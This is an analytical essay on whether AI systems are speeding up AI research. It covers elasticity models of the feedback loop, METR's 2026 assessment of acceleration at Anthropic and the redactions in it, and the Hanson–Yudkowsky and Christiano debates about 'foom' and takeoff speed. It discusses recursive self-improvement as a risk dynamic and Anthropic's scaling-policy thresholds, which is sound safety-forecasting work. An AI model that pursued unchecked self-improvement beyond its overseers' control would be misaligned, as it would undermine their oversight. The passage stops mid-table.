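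Researchers cannot tell hyperbolic growth from slower kinds of superexponential growth using a short, noisy series of data. Ord adds that even perfect measurements would not be enough, because whether growth ever becomes infinite depends on its entire future course.

Ord thinks METR time horizons are probably the wrong measure for detecting an intelligence explosion. A system's time horizon could go to infinity simply because it had stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. It might still learn slowly, lack creativity, or use far more compute than another system doing the same tasks. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

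### Several loops and a first estimate

Cunningham and colleagues take a more practical approach than Ord by asking whether the feedback is strong enough now. They draw AI development as a network of quantities that affect one another. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If a 1% improvement in software makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability makes research 0.3% faster, the elasticity along the whole path is 2 × 0.3, or 0.6.

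Their basic model has two loops. In one, existing software affects the search for more, usually by making it harder to improve software by another 1%. The other is what they call the core feedback loop: better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better software. When the two effects together have an elasticity above one, a 1% improvement in software makes later improvements arrive more than 1% faster, and progress accelerates without any increase in staff or compute. With r summarising the first loop, they can rewrite the condition as:

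r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software) > 1

They set r at one, based on the threefold growth rates described above. They estimate the last term from the relationship between training compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A 1% increase in compute raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and they assume that a 1% improvement in software does the same. The loop sustains itself only if those 0.065 points add at least 1% to research effort, which means a full point has to add at least about 15%.

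To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop 56% of the strength it needs. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

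Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The value of r is just as uncertain. The table shows the strength of the loop under different assumptions about the gain and r, with one as the threshold.

| Gain in engineers' productivity over 16 ECI points | r = 1.0 | r = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
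| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

Only the most favourable combination passes the threshold, and only if a gain in engineers' productivity counts as an equal gain in research effort. If researchers account for a third of what goes into research, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6. The gain per ECI point is then about 3%, and the loop falls below the threshold even if r is 2.1.

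The loop may also be stronger now than the 9% figure implies, because that figure is an average over more than a year in which AI became more useful to researchers. If one of the two doublings in the fourfold gain came with the last four of the 16 points, each of those points added more than 17%. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been increasing, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their calculation supports only the conclusion that, on average since early 2025, the feedback was probably too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself.

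This estimate leaves out slower loops that run through the economy. A company with more capable AI can earn more money or attract more investment, and use it to buy chips and data for the next model. These effects add to the core loop, so progress could accelerate even if that loop stayed below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues use a general theory of such networks from Davidson and colleagues (2026), who show that a loop through output and compute could in principle be strong enough without any software feedback. But a loop that requires new data centres and chip factories can go no faster than their construction.

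Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The core loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could therefore improve faster at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and programming, while improving at its old pace in work that is harder to check. They think this is more likely in the near term than faster progress in every area. Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress, for example if AI researchers found a way for AI systems to learn from far fewer examples, but this isn't guaranteed in their model.

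### Thorstad's objection from diminishing returns

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find in almost every field of research. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. In computing, engineers kept Moore's law going from 1971 to 2014 even though their research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

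He does not think AI researchers would escape this problem. Their ability to handle larger bodies of knowledge than people can would help, but the main difficulty is that any sensible researcher, human or AI, makes the easy discoveries first and is left with harder ones. Even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

The standard model already accounts for diminishing returns through the exponent β. They slow each round down, but growth still accelerates if research effort increases fast enough to make up for them. In Thorstad's example of computer chips, capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is about 21 doublings, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is about four. Dividing 21 by four gives an r of about five, far above the threshold, even though Thorstad chose chips as a clear case of declining productivity.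 If each doubling in capacity had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have accelerated sharply.

This calculation shows that evidence of diminishing returns cannot settle whether AI research could speed itself up unless we also know how fast research effort would grow. It does not make AI software a special case in the other direction. A high r in the past doesn't guarantee a high r later. Chip makers also had to spend far more on factories, and they are now close to physical limits, with transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom.

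Thorstad's objection is more damaging to Nick Bostrom's well-known argument for an explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed that intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied to improving it, divided by the difficulty of improvement. He derived hyperbolic growth by assuming that computer systems had doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that improvement was getting easier. But effort had risen enormously, so the derivation fails. Estimates of r do not depend on it, because they account for the growth in effort.

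Thorstad also objects that intelligence does not grow in proportion to computing power. He cites Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. If the number of transistors on a chip measured intelligence, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years, which he finds implausible.

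Ord partly answers this by discussing how progress is measured. Players' ratings in chess and Go are logarithms of their strength, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same progress can therefore look linear or exponential, depending on the scale. This answer does not obviously apply to weather forecasts, however, and the standard model avoids the problem only by counting equally capable researchers. Thorstad can reasonably reply that many copies of a human-level researcher are not yet a machine far more intelligent than any human.

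Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than many forecasts of rapid progress make, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that diminishing returns may not much hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Davidson's best guess, a 100- to 1,000-fold gain in software efficiency, would need far less sustained growth than the explosion Thorstad rejects. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's evidence about drugs, crops and chips and still think that AI systems doing research might make five years of software progress in one year.

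## How strong the feedback was in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from a single company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. But outsiders can check only part of the evidence, and a feedback loop can double the pace of progress without being strong enough to sustain itself.

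### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and measurements of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld a few other pieces of information.

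The main published result uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the company can also apply to models used only internally. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15. The best public scores on Epoch AI's index have risen at close to that earlier rate since 2024, by 14 to 15 points a year.

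These scores rise roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the points gained in a year requires squaring the factor by which effective compute grows. If effective compute used to grow 15-fold in a year, it would have to grow 225-fold for scores to rise twice as fast.

Based on AECI and other evidence, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly helps human researchers and seldom makes fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that autonomous work will soon matter more.

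Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

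The reported doubling doesn't look like a marketing claim that METR simply repeated. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, but its public statements had been more cautious than METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that a report Anthropic published in August put the speed-up from AI below twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97.

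Whether the figure is slightly below or slightly above two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The policy includes a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than compute or other inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. She thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version.

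METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the models Anthropic had earlier, on 15 July. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Other explanations for the steeper curve

Progress could look faster than it is for several reasons, some of which METR raises itself. AECI covers tasks that a computer program or language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani contrast these with "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and on which progress may not have sped up at all. A return to normal would also look like an acceleration if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow, or if the index understates it.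 For example, if the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year is only 1.45 times as fast.

The estimate has also risen as the data has grown to include more models. Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October and which outsiders cannot test.

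thezvi grants that the released models alone could show a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and no other change in the rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. But when dprkay redrew METR's chart, a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted well. Mythos is a larger family of models than Opus, which Anthropic had previously treated as its largest. If moving to a larger family produced part of the gain, that part will not recur each year, and the continuing pace is about 25 points a year instead of 29.

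After METR published its study, the blogger nostalgebraist offered a more serious alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, based on comparing the companies separately. The best scores on Epoch AI's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by a similar factor. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because they were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic may simply have gotten the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

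This fits METR's view that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace up since. Cotra argues that faster progress uses up the easy improvements faster, so research effort must grow faster to sustain that pace. Suppose research effort has to triple each year for software efficiency to triple. Effort would then have to grow ninefold a year for efficiency to grow ninefold, which is twice the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If additional people and chips still supply only a factor of three, AI has to supply another factor of three every year, because the pace would gradually fall back if AI's help stayed constant.

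OpenAI's experience weakens this argument. On nostalgebraist's reading, OpenAI's scores kept rising along the steeper trend after 2024, even though coding agents could not have started the change. A new training method can apparently open up enough new improvements to sustain a faster pace for some time. METR may have good evidence that Anthropic's case is different, but its reasons for attributing the continued pace to AI are redacted. Its judgement deserves weight because it saw the data, but nostalgebraist's explanation remains plausible to those who haven't.

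### How much came from AI

According to Infobae, METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, though the estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic now progresses at 1.9 times its old rate, AI contributes 0.72 of the 0.9 increase and everything else contributes 0.18. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate, or about 18 AECI points a year instead of 29.

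The rate without AI is 1.14 if the causes multiply one another instead of adding up, and 1.45 if AI accounts for only half of the acceleration. The 1.9 is also an average over a year, but the 80% applies to October 2026. METR thinks AI's contribution grew during that year, so its average share was probably below 80%. Researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, so "without AI" here means without any more help than they had then.

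If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have made researchers more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates how much faster in three steps. The first is to work out how much software progress has sped up, given that training compute also contributes to AI progress and has not sped up. If software supplies half of all progress, it has to advance three times as fast to double the total, and if it supplies two-thirds, it has to advance two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's result, she uses a range of two to three times.

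Next, she assumes that researchers' work and compute for experiments matter equally for software progress. Doubling one of them then multiplies research output by only the square root of two. To make software progress two to three times as fast by speeding up researchers alone, AI has to make them four to nine times as fast. Finally, a faster pace uses up easy improvements, so the speed-up has to increase over time, and her estimate for October 2026 is about tenfold. She compares this to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

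Her estimate depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work has a weight of one third, as its share of the cost of developing a model suggests, she would have to cube the range of two to three instead of squaring it. Researchers would then have to be eight to 27 times as fast, even before she allows for improvements being harder to make. Speed-ups near the top of that range are hard to believe, so either AI also reduces the compute that experiments need, or it caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

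### Self-reports, code and autonomous work

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was about double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

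Earlier self-reports met similar doubts. The LessWrong user wunan quotes an account of a previous Anthropic document in which heavy AI users reported a median gain of 2 times and a mean gain of more than 3 times. One reader did not believe it because METR had found that people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up their own work. In *Featured Research*, METR doubts even the smaller gains, of 1.4 to 2 times, that technical workers reported in its own survey.

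Cotra notes that 12 is surprisingly close to her estimate of ten, but the agreement is weak support because modest changes to her assumptions produce answers ranging from four to 27.

How a company surveys its staff also matters. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. It objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion about risk, but largely because of evidence from outside the survey. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR had come to believe that this was happening.

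Measuring code volume avoids relying on people's own sense of their productivity. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That share doesn't measure how much faster the work goes. Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From that increase, METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive.

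The inference depends on how coding combines with the rest of a researcher's job. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and that each experiment needs a fixed amount of both. Even if coding became instant, they would have time to run at most twice as many experiments, which would need twice as much code. On these assumptions, the amount of code could rise eightfold only if they also wrote code they didn't need. If code can partly substitute for other work, as economists' standard models allow, the whole eightfold rise can be useful. In the simplest such model, researchers become 2.8 times as productive if coding has a weight of one half, and twice as productive if it has a weight of one third.

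Kwa assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and so do some readers of his note on LessWrong. One wrote that engineers can now test more product ideas for less money, but find good ones about as often as before. When code takes almost no effort to write, people have reason to write code that once wouldn't have been worth the trouble. The eightfold rise is therefore good evidence that coding has become much easier, but weaker evidence that research has.

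Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

Claude's share of the work cannot by itself explain a doubled pace. If Claude completed 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as ever, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of the speed-up would have to come from Claude helping people with work they still lead, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic likewise describes large gaps in Claude's judgement in choosing engineering and research goals. McCandlish summarises METR's findings as showing that AI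 cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Revenue is an even less direct indicator. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. But this could happen without any company's growth speeding up. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose as Anthropic's share of revenue increased. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second.

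### Naam's evidence from real work

Naam argues that benchmarks give a misleading picture of how much AI can contribute to research. His main evidence is the gap between benchmarks and real work, which his November essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts at a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

Employees already know the project they are working on, and Naam estimates that this calls for a correction of up to tenfold. A full tenfold correction would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four. It would not explain why task length in real work at OpenAI also grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October 2026, because if real tasks were always 33 times shorter than benchmark tasks, both lengths would still double at the same rate.

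Naam could therefore be right that AI is improving much faster at tasks a computer can grade than at the work researchers need done. METR notes the same limitation in its own result. If AECI measures the easily graded tasks but the feedback loop depends on the work researchers need done, AECI could rise twice as fast without AI becoming useful for research twice as fast.

But four months is a short period, and staff don't give AI a fixed set of tasks. As agents improve, people tend to give them harder work, which can keep the success rate flat even when the agents are doing more. Task length also measures what AI can finish alone, while most of the acceleration METR found came from AI helping people. A researcher who checks an agent's work every 15 minutes could still get through a day's work much faster. Figures from OpenAI and Google also can't rule out a speed-up at Anthropic. Naam's data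 are better evidence against autonomous AI soon taking over research than against AI assistance greatly speeding it up.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

METR saw no strong diminishing returns and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. Whether the loop could keep accelerating progress without more staff and compute is a separate question. Suppose that outside inputs, mainly hiring and more compute, produce ten points of progress a year. AI that is ten points better helps researchers make another five points of progress, which lead to another 2.5, and so on, until the total approaches 20 points a year. The feedback has doubled the pace, but it will not raise the pace further if the outside inputs stay on trend, and progress would gradually slow without them.

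In this example the loop has a strength of one half, because each point of progress eventually produces half a point more. For any strength f below one:

pace with feedback = pace without feedback / (1 − f)

Acceleration becomes self-sustaining at a strength of one or more, because each point then produces at least one further point and the sum has no limit. The table applies the formula to METR's range, assuming that the pace has settled.

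| Pace compared with before | Share of acceleration due to AI | Pace without the added AI help | Strength of loop | Increase needed to reach one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 80% | 1.06 times | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 50% | 1.45 times | 0.24 | 4.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 80% | 1.18 times | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 80% | 1.40 times | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

All four rows are below the threshold, as is Cunningham and colleagues' main estimate of 0.56. But the pace has probably not settled, since AI has contributed heavily for only about a year. A loop with a strength above one would also reach a doubled pace before progress became faster still. Equally, a single large improvement in research tools could raise the pace temporarily.

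Naam calculated in his September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its strength between 0.1 and 0.2 on the table's scale, so feedback would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. Productivity gains of two to four times among Anthropic's engineers imply a similar range if researchers account for a third of research effort. METR's central estimate, published two months later, implies a stronger loop, and only the bottom of METR's range agrees with Naam. He may therefore have underestimated the feedback, but everything METR published is compatible with his main conclusion that the loop was still too weak to sustain itself.

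Measuring the pace again would help to distinguish between the possibilities. If the loop is moderately strong, Anthropic should keep gaining roughly 29 AECI points a year. If it were gaining about 46 a year by October 2027, three times the old rate, the natural explanation would be that the loop had strengthened further, unless compute or staff had also begun to grow faster. METR's present data are too noisy for this test, since even the average change over a year has an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Kinniment and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

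A slowdown in compute growth would give better evidence of how strong the feedback is. Training compute can probably keep growing fivefold a year only until about 2028. If the feedback is too weak to sustain acceleration on its own, halving the growth rate of all outside inputs should eventually halve the pace of progress. Progress that kept speeding up after compute and hiring had levelled off would be direct evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

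AI companies would not have to wait until then. They could randomly assign similar research projects to teams using an older model and teams using the newest one, give each team the same compute, and compare how long the teams take to reach the same improvement. They could then divide the gain in research speed by the difference between the models' scores to get the gain per point, which is the quantity that matters. If software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles, the loop needs a gain of about 15% for each point on the index. Even if all of Cotra's tenfold speed-up of researchers came within the last year's 29 points, it would amount to about 8% a point, or about 4% if researchers' work counts for half of research effort.

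## Whether self-improvement breaks the trend or belongs to it

By late 2026 AI had probably helped one company to progress almost twice as fast as before, although the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself. Some people would call this the start of a break with every earlier trend, and others a continuation. Past data would be little help in predicting what follows a break, but if the trend is continuing, forecasters can measure the acceleration as it builds.

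### Yudkowsky's case for a break

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question in late 2008. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a leap, within weeks or hours, to an AI far more intelligent than anything else. He later added that his argument would still matter if the leap took two years.

His case rests on the difference between what does the improving and what is improved. Natural selection improved brains for hundreds of millions of years, but brains did almost nothing to improve natural selection. People then improved their tools, farms and sciences, and each discovery made others easier, so progress sped up. But every generation did this work with much the same brain. An AI that can rewrite its own methods of thinking has no such fixed part. If someone asks it for a better algorithm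 for storing and retrieving memories, and it uses such an algorithm itself, it can install the new one and tackle the next problem with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to reinvesting the interest from a bond that pays $10 a year. An owner who spends the interest receives $30 over three years, while one who uses it to buy more bonds earns compound interest. Similarly, y = f(t), where progress depends only on time, becomes dy/dt = f(y), where the rate of progress depends on the progress already made. He concluded that improvement would either die out or keep accelerating, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. He did not think that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI more precisely by solving such an equation.

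The standard model of AI research partly supports him, since growth is exactly exponential only if the returns to research, r, equal one, and there is no reason to expect that. But if r is close to one, growth departs from a steady exponential slowly. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software progress is only twice as fast after a thousandfold gain in efficiency. With r at 0.7, it has slowed to about a third of its original pace. Over a few doublings, growth in either case would look almost exponential.

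Yudkowsky's own illustration has the same weakness. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more and grows if it leads to 1.0006. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles in about 1,155 rounds. A round in a reactor takes a fraction of a second, so the number doubles within minutes. If a round took three months, as it might for a new AI model, doubling would take almost 290 years. Crossing a threshold therefore has sudden effects only if the rounds are short or the loop is well past the threshold, which is why Ord gives so much weight to the length of a round.

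Yudkowsky also thought that forecasters should have plotted progress against the effort that produced it, rather than against time. Economists now do roughly this when they estimate r. So even if he is right that trends over time stop being a guide once AI does the work, the past relationship between effort and results may still help predict progress.

He used evidence from biology this way himself. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and evolution took only a few million years to produce it from something like a chimpanzee's. He concluded that evolution had not met steeply diminishing returns on improving brains before it reached human intelligence. That is reasonable evidence about brains, but it doesn't show how quickly AI researchers will run out of improvements beyond that level.

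### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an AI able to change its own design would be something new. But he pointed out that dozens of new factors had affected growth over the past few million years, and only three events had caused a large and lasting increase in its rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He credited all three mainly to better ways of spreading innovations. He therefore thought that AI's ability to redesign itself was unlikely to cause another jump unless there was a specific reason to think it unusually powerful.

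Hanson's main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build better tools, then use those tools to build even better ones. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users. He thought minds resemble cities in this respect. New York works well because of countless details that nobody fully understands, and even a brilliant theory would not let a planner redesign it all at once.

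Hanson has kept to this position. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces his list of 15 reasons for doubt, including that overall design had made only a modest difference in 60 years of AI research and that a few geniuses do not produce most progress. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), Hanson objects that the "foom" story requires a new method of self-improvement that is far faster than any before it, works on a very wide range of tasks, and keeps working over many orders of magnitude.

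Events since 2008 have mostly supported Hanson's view of where AI progress comes from. No small team with a secret insight has overtaken everyone else, and the leading models come from large companies that depend on hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of hardware. But his argument is weaker if a company can run a million AI researchers, because the community of contributors could then fit in one data centre. These contributors would be less varied than the ones Hanson describes, though, since copies of one model are likely to have similar ideas and would not be solving the problems of millions of different users.

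Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed less about speed than their debate suggests. Hanson expected the economy to enter a much faster era, and Yudkowsky's replies in 2008 took him to mean that output would double about once a month. But Hanson rejected the idea that one project would reach that era alone. According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the Hanson and Yudkowsky volume, Hanson put the odds that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful below 1%, and Yudkowsky put them above 10%.

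### Christiano's case for a continuation

Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that someone will build a slightly less powerful AI before anyone builds an extremely powerful one, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make. The earlier AI would be nearly as useful, so growth would already have sped up by the time the more powerful one arrived.

The argument applies to AI research. Before AI can do all of a researcher's work, it will do some of it, which makes the researcher faster and brings the next model sooner. That model then does a little more of the work. On this view, self-improvement starts gradually, and the acceleration should appear in the data well before AI can do the research alone.

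*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes two situations in which technology jumps instead of improving gradually. One is when few people are working on a problem, as with powered flight, so a small team can make several breakthroughs in quick succession. This hardly describes AI today. The other is when a device does nothing until every part is in place, as with the atomic bomb. Technologies more often develop as guns did. Early guns were worse than crossbows in several ways, and they improved through a long series of separate inventions.

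As evidence that intelligence might be more like the bomb, Yudkowsky points to humans and chimpanzees, which share about 95% of their DNA but differ enormously in what they can build. He called this only a light suggestion that general intelligence has a critical threshold. The usual reply is that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and favoured intelligence only indirectly and some of the time. AI developers deliberately look for useful abilities, so they are less likely to miss a valuable system that falls just short of the threshold. This reply weakens the comparison, but it doesn't prove that every ability has useful intermediate levels.

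AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress, at the past rate, arrive at once. The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise by about 15 points a year, so a model 30 points above that trend would be a two-year jump. Large jumps are very rare in technology generally, and AI Impacts found no convincing argument that AI is much more prone to them than other technologies, though it regards the matter as open.

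### Continuous does not mean slow

Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still very steep.

A simplified example shows how a steady change can have abrupt effects. Suppose AI does its share of the work in a research programme instantly, people do the rest at their usual speed, and AI's share rises by ten percentage points a year.

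| Year | Share of research that AI does | Speed of research compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 70% | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 80% | 5 times |
| 4 | 90% | 10 times |
| 5 | 100% | no limit from human work |

AI's share never jumps. The first two years show the modest acceleration that Christiano's argument predicts, but the last year looks like the leap that Yudkowsky described. In practice, experiments and computing power would limit the final speed. Still, the example shows that a continuous process can give several years' warning and then end abruptly. The early figures are little help in predicting that end unless someone also knows how much human work remains.

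If the technical problems are equally hard either way, powerful AI arrives sooner through continuous progress than through a sudden jump, because weaker systems will already have sped up the work. Christiano expects progress to be continuous, yet his 2026 forecast included a reasonable chance of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year.

### New methods inside an old trend

A third possibility is that the trend has always depended on new processes, so adding another need not break it. Steady progress in computer chess similarly depended on rapid change in something else. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, notes that chess programs' ratings rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Anyone who extended the line was also assuming that computing power would keep multiplying.

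AI's capability trends have depended on new methods as well as more computing power. The doubling time of METR's time horizon fell from about seven months to about four after human researchers developed reasoning models in 2024. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2023 would have been relying on some new method without knowing what it would be, and would still have underestimated progress.

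However, reasoning models are not purely an example of a new method. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) says that the reasoning these models produce is plausibly already improving the training data for their successors. This is a feedback loop, because one model's output becomes an input to the next, even though no AI has taken over a researcher's job.

Yudkowsky proposed a way to separate the two in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 post from the same debate. A commenter had argued that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers. Yudkowsky asked how much slower the next chips would come if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. The seal matters because engineers who could open the boxes and copy the designs would gain from knowing a better method, whether or not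 faster computers helped them think of new ones.

For AI, the equivalent would be to let researchers keep every training method they know but take away the newest models as research assistants. The amount that progress slowed would show how much of it had come from the feedback of models helping with research, rather than from the methods.

The timing of accelerations is a weaker test, but it needs no experiment. If a new method caused an acceleration, the burst of progress should fade as researchers use up the improvements the method makes possible, and a company that copies it should get a similar burst even if its own models are worse. If the cause was feedback, with AI models speeding up AI research, the effect should grow as models improve and be largest where researchers have the best models. OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024 and Anthropic's accelerated by a similar factor a year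 later, which fits the spread of a method at least as well as it fits feedback.

### A straight line that needs self-improvement

Self-improvement can also keep a trend going without accelerating it. Suppose that computing power and better algorithms each supply half of AI progress, and the contribution from computing power falls by 50%. Total progress drops to three-quarters of its old rate. To restore the old rate, algorithms have to supply three-quarters of the old total instead of half, so self-improvement would have to make them advance 1.5 times as fast.

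Genewein and colleagues use growth rates in which the computing power that a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold a year, spending grows 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold annual growth in effective compute, which they round down to ten. The table shows how fast algorithms would have to improve to keep the total at 11.25 if computing power grew more slowly. The last column compares logarithms because the rates compound.

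| What happens to computing power | Its yearly growth | Algorithmic growth needed | Algorithmic progress compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|
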